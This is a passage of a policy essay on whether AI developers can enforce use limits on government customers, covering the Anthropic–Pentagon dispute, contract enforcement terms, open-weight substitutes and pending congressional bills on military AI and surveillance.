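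Lavabit failed to protect its customers' connections because it held a master key. The day after Lavabit closed, Silent Circle shut its own encrypted email service and destroyed the stored messages, although it had received no government demand. Closing before an order arrives protects customers much better than closing after one, but they still lose their mail.

A large AI company can realistically withdraw one product from one country, as Apple did with its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain, or give up one customer. This works only if the company can afford the loss, and its remaining customers may end up with a less private service. The company is very unlikely to close completely, because it would be giving up a huge business and its weights would still exist for a government to demand or a buyer to acquire.

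### Public support, staff and rival companies

Anthropic gained customers by refusing the Pentagon in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that consumers drove "unprecedented demand" for Claude after the designation. OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time, faced a backlash. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on one Saturday and that Sam Altman publicly acknowledged the company had rushed the announcement.

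OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened their surveillance terms soon afterwards. The timing suggests that public anger helped, though OpenAI may have wanted the changes anyway. Publicity didn't help Anthropic in its negotiations, and Judge Lin found that it had provoked the government's punishment.

Staff can put pressure on their employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work, and Maven later became the platform on which the Pentagon used Claude. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and the following year it agreed to classified military work.

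Staff at rival companies also supported Anthropic in court. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists a brief filed on 13 March by employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage the people who understand AI best from debating its possible misuse. Lin cited their brief when she found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

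Four technology trade associations warned that the dispute could drive suppliers away. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies unsure whether they had to redesign products they had made with Claude's help. The associations argue that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

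There is little sign so far that leading AI companies have done so. The associations filed their brief on 22 April, and nine days later the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies. OpenAI told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but also took on classified work that Anthropic had been doing. Such deals made it easier for the Pentagon to manage without Anthropic, even as rivals helped the company argue its case.

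### Contract terms that make a limit easier to enforce

A developer can't contract out of a compulsory power, but it can negotiate terms that make a breach easier to discover and quicker to act on.

| Term | What it adds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to suspend service immediately | The developer can stop a forbidden use before a long dispute ends | It can't suspend a model that runs on the government's computers |
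| Logs that users can't alter | Evidence of what officials asked the model to do | Secrecy rules may keep the logs from the developer and the court |
| Audits by a cleared outsider | A check on uses the developer can't see | The auditor may depend on the officials under review |
| Fixed payment for each breach | The developer needn't prove a financial loss | Officials can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided |
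| Notice when another agency demands the information | Time to object before it spreads | A secrecy order can forbid the notice |
| Short contract with no automatic renewal | A regular chance to leave or renegotiate | The agency can also leave |

Logs and audits would probably help most, because a developer can't use its right to suspend service if it doesn't know the agency has broken a limit. An agency's inspector general already has security clearances and some independence, and could report whether the agency had kept to the limit, without revealing any operation. But the president can remove an inspector general, as Trump did at the Pentagon in January 2025.

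A developer could also build an expiry date into an installed model, so that it stops working unless the company renews it. This would give the company some technical means of enforcing a contractual right to exit. But it would resemble the "kill switch" the Pentagon feared, and Anthropic did well before Judge Lin partly because it had no such switch. An expiry date that both sides agree on in advance would be easier to defend than a switch the company could use at any moment, though the difference might not matter to an officer during a war.

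The best time to ask for such terms is before the customer has alternatives. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, so Anthropic was in an unusually strong position in 2024 and 2025. It kept its two bans but had no way to check compliance with them.

### Substitutes, approvals and secrecy

The Pentagon has made it harder for any one supplier to regain that position. Michael now calls its reliance on a single model a mistake. Sankar says it uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, and that the people who build its applications choose among them. If one company refuses a task, a user may be able to switch to another company's model.

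Developers would have more leverage if they all refused the same use, but agreeing to do so could break competition law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies could argue that they wanted to prevent harm rather than raise prices, and the Court has protected some political boycotts. A cautious company would still set its limits independently and publish them, so that its rivals could choose to adopt the same ones.

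The government can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. The Pentagon already uses Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Sankar. In a conversation published by Interconnects on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball said he felt that the gap between open models and the best American ones had widened. If so, leading developers would keep some leverage over the hardest work, such as finding new flaws in well-defended software. They would have little over the tasks that largely make up mass surveillance, such as translating phone calls or sorting location records, because an older model may be good enough for those.

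The companies with the most capable models also have the most to lose in a dispute with officials. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the White House had no specific legal authority to intervene in the deployment of Mythos. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have damaged an already poor relationship. The export letter in June showed how quickly officials could restrict a model by legal order. A developer that sells to the government also needs security clearances and approvals for its cloud systems, so it has several reasons to avoid a fight over one contract term.

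Secrecy can deprive a developer of all public support. Anthropic's customers, rivals and employees could take sides because newspapers covered the dispute. A company that receives a FISA directive or a British notice usually has to argue in private. When Levison closed Lavabit, he told his customers that he had refused to "become complicit in crimes against the American people". He couldn't tell them what the FBI had demanded until a court unsealed the records that October.

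## Who should set the limits, and could legislation make them hold?

Elected governments have a better claim than suppliers to decide how armies and intelligence agencies use AI, but a supplier can accept that and still refuse to sell. Congress has decided very little about this, which weakens the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was overriding democracy. A statute would hold better than a contract, because it applies whichever company supplies the model and officials can't negotiate it away. Secret legal interpretations, exceptions and barriers to suing could still undermine a statute. As of 5 December 2026, the main proposals were in the annual defence bill, and none was law.

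### The case for leaving it to elected governments

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company could "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president.

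They also had no say in what limits the company set. Two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court noted that it reportedly didn't object to agencies using Claude on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages (ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). Another company might have set different limits for equally private reasons.

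Rozenshtein (2026) expresses some sympathy with the Pentagon in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. He also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029, and a supplier such as xAI that refuses to let its model help with asylum claims or civil rights enforcement. He argues that the president should be free to drop that supplier.

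The Pentagon also objects that a model might refuse a task in combat. This is a good argument against limits that a commander first discovers during a battle, but a weaker one against limits that officials read and accepted before they signed, as they did with Anthropic's.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told the San Francisco court that current models are "not capable of reliably carrying out lethal autonomous warfare", according to FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which free-speech and digital rights groups filed to support Anthropic.

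The F-35 comparison is weaker against the argument about reliability. Lockheed doesn't choose missions, but it does tell the air force how much weight the wings can carry. But the reliability argument holds only until the models improve, and it hardly applies to surveillance. Kaplan's main worry there was that officials would use Claude to infringe Americans' rights, and a more accurate model could make that easier.

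The ACLU and CDT point to the trade in personal data to support Amodei's claim that surveillance law is out of date. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from communications companies, but it doesn't stop them from buying similar data from a broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone-location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that ruling narrow and says it doesn't address purchases. An agency could therefore buy location records for thousands of unnamed phones, have a model work out who owns them, and consider all of it lawful.

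Michael objected to a company adding rules to those Congress has passed. The main weakness in his position is that Congress hasn't passed rules for most of what AI makes possible. The standard for autonomous weapons, for example, comes from a Pentagon directive. Anthropic also wasn't making policy for the government in any strong sense, since the Pentagon could buy from another company and did so.

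### Why Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide

Rozenshtein thinks a company is free to refuse work it finds objectionable and the government is free to take its business elsewhere, but "neither side gets to conscript the other". He warned in February that Anthropic's stance couldn't constrain the government, because it would get an unrestricted model from a competitor. By October the Pentagon had largely done so. He argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president.

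He suggests that Congress could regulate the buyer, by specifying which AI systems the military may purchase and on what conditions, or the seller, by requiring or forbidding certain features. Rules for the buyer look easier to defend in court. If courts accept that a developer's training choices are protected speech, as FIRE et al. argue, developers could challenge a law requiring safeguards, but a law about what soldiers may do with a model doesn't raise that problem.

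Rozenshtein also believes that if Congress had legislated on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military and the government would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. That seems optimistic, because Congress might have voted to allow what Anthropic refuses to support. The company would then have had the same argument with the Pentagon, but with a weaker claim that the law was out of date.

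Congress could also vote on particular uses instead of writing general rules. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would let Congress judge a real system, though busy legislators might approve most requests without much scrutiny.

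### What a statute changes

Suppose Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI to build profiles of Americans without a court order. The rule would apply to Claude, to ChatGPT, to an open-weight model an officer downloaded for free, and to software the Pentagon wrote itself. A contracting officer couldn't give up the rule for a lower price when renewing a contract, and a defence secretary couldn't cancel it by memorandum, as Hegseth did with restrictive contract terms in January.

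The statute would also change what existing contracts allow. An "any lawful use" clause covers only lawful uses, so it would stop covering the profiles as soon as the law took effect. A developer whose filters blocked the profiles would be helping the government obey the law. The Pentagon would then struggle to argue that blocking them made the developer a supply-chain risk, even under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of that term.

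A breach of a statutory limit would also be easier to review. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate it without waiting for a supplier to complain. Someone with the right to sue might get an injunction, whereas a developer suing over its contract can usually get only money.

However, a statute binds only the agencies it covers. A rule for the Pentagon would also bind the NSA, but not the immigration authorities, which already use AI to find leads and choose whom to investigate.

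### How a statutory limit can fail

Government lawyers can interpret a statute in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA relied on it for years to collect records of almost every phone call in the United States, on the theory that some might be useful later. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Officials could stretch the word "profile" in a similar way. They might say that a model which ranks unnamed phones by how suspicious their movements look isn't profiling anyone until an analyst asks for a name.

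Government lawyers sometimes approve what a statute plainly forbids. After the September 2001 attacks, the Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised that the president could order wiretapping without the warrants that FISA required. Congress could reduce this risk by making agencies publish their legal interpretations, or at least show them to the relevant committees.

People who suspect that an agency has broken the law may also be unable to sue. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own, and people under secret surveillance rarely know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they couldn't show that agencies would intercept their messages. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had public evidence that the NSA was copying internet traffic, but a federal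 appeals court ended its case in 2021 to protect state secrets. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury.

Exceptions are another weakness. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. But the defence secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than a trained human operator, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That condition is sensible if somebody independent measures the errors. A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt certain continuously supervised weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided Congress is told and doesn't object.

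Congress can also repeal a limit, or let it expire, as it did with Section 702 in June. But a repeal requires a public vote in both chambers and usually the president's signature, so opponents get some warning.

### The 2027 defence bill

Five senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Most would require human control over the use of force, along with testing and training. The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of several in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it finished on 10 June. The House version is less demanding.

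| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Bans lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Tells the Pentagon to update its own directive |
| Surveillance inside the US | Bans certain uses of AI | No ban reported |
| Nuclear weapons | Bans AI from deciding to launch or detonate them | No ban reported |
| Failures | Requires a central record of incidents | Requires a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

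The Senate's bans are stronger than Slotkin's because they have no waiver. Under the text, human control requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, step in and stop it, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's directive has never clearly defined "appropriate" human judgment, so these details would give an inspector general something definite to check.

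The bill would not give Anthropic everything it asked for. The company wanted to rule out lethal autonomous warfare, but the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill's surveillance terms are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The bill would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

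The bans also leave out most of the software that helps people choose targets. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that xAI's Grok had contributed to work in the Maven system that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes. The ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply if an officer approved each strike, however little time the officer had. The Senate bill sets review and training requirements for AI used in targeting, but Just Security notes that none of the proposals deals with the speed and scale of such campaigns.

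By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No final compromise had been publicly reported by 5 December. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators could drop the Senate's bans or add waivers to them.

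### Narrowing the powers to compel and exclude

A ban on certain uses protects the public whichever company supplies the model, but it doesn't protect a developer that wants a stricter limit than the law requires. To protect that developer, Congress would have to narrow the powers that officials can use against a company that refuses to allow a lawful use.

The clearest attempt to make limits hold through legislation is the House bill that would restrict the Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers to declared emergencies. The administration has little reason to welcome it. In September, Trump said the Act and other existing laws already gave the government enough power to deal with AI threats, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Congress could still use the Act's approaching expiry to insist on changes.

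The six Senate bills on military AI focus on how the Pentagon builds, tests and uses its systems, and it is unclear whether any pending bill would narrow the supply-chain statutes. Congress could reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading with a short amendment saying that "manipulate" covers only covert or malicious acts, or that a restriction the supplier openly disclosed before the sale isn't a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from that supplier, but it couldn't use the statute to stop contractors from using the supplier's products in their military work.

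### What the frontier AI bills leave out

Three other bills, none of which has become law, would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

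The comparison lists no limit on what agencies may do with the information they obtain. The full texts may contain confidentiality rules, but a rule against disclosure, like the one in the Trade Secrets Act, doesn't restrict use. This omission could matter most under the SAFE AI Act, because an evaluator working inside the developer's offices might see the hacking write-up the day engineers finished it, before anyone could attach the condition "for defensive use only". Unless the final law said otherwise, the evaluator's agency might be free to share the method with an intelligence service.

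Congress already has a model for a better rule. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about hacking threats, and it lets agencies use what they receive only for listed purposes, including protecting computer systems, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Agencies generally can't use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, and inspectors general report on compliance every two years.

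A developer that shared the write-up under this Act would have statutory limits close to its own condition. An intelligence service that used the method for ordinary spying would probably violate the Act, but one that used it to break into a terrorist group's server to stop an attack could cite the exception for preventing deaths. Nobody has tested whether a weakness in an AI model counts as threat information under the Act, but Congress could easily add it.

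A stopgap measure keeps the 2015 Act in force only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the Act lapses, its limits will still apply to information that companies have already shared, but not to anything they share afterwards.
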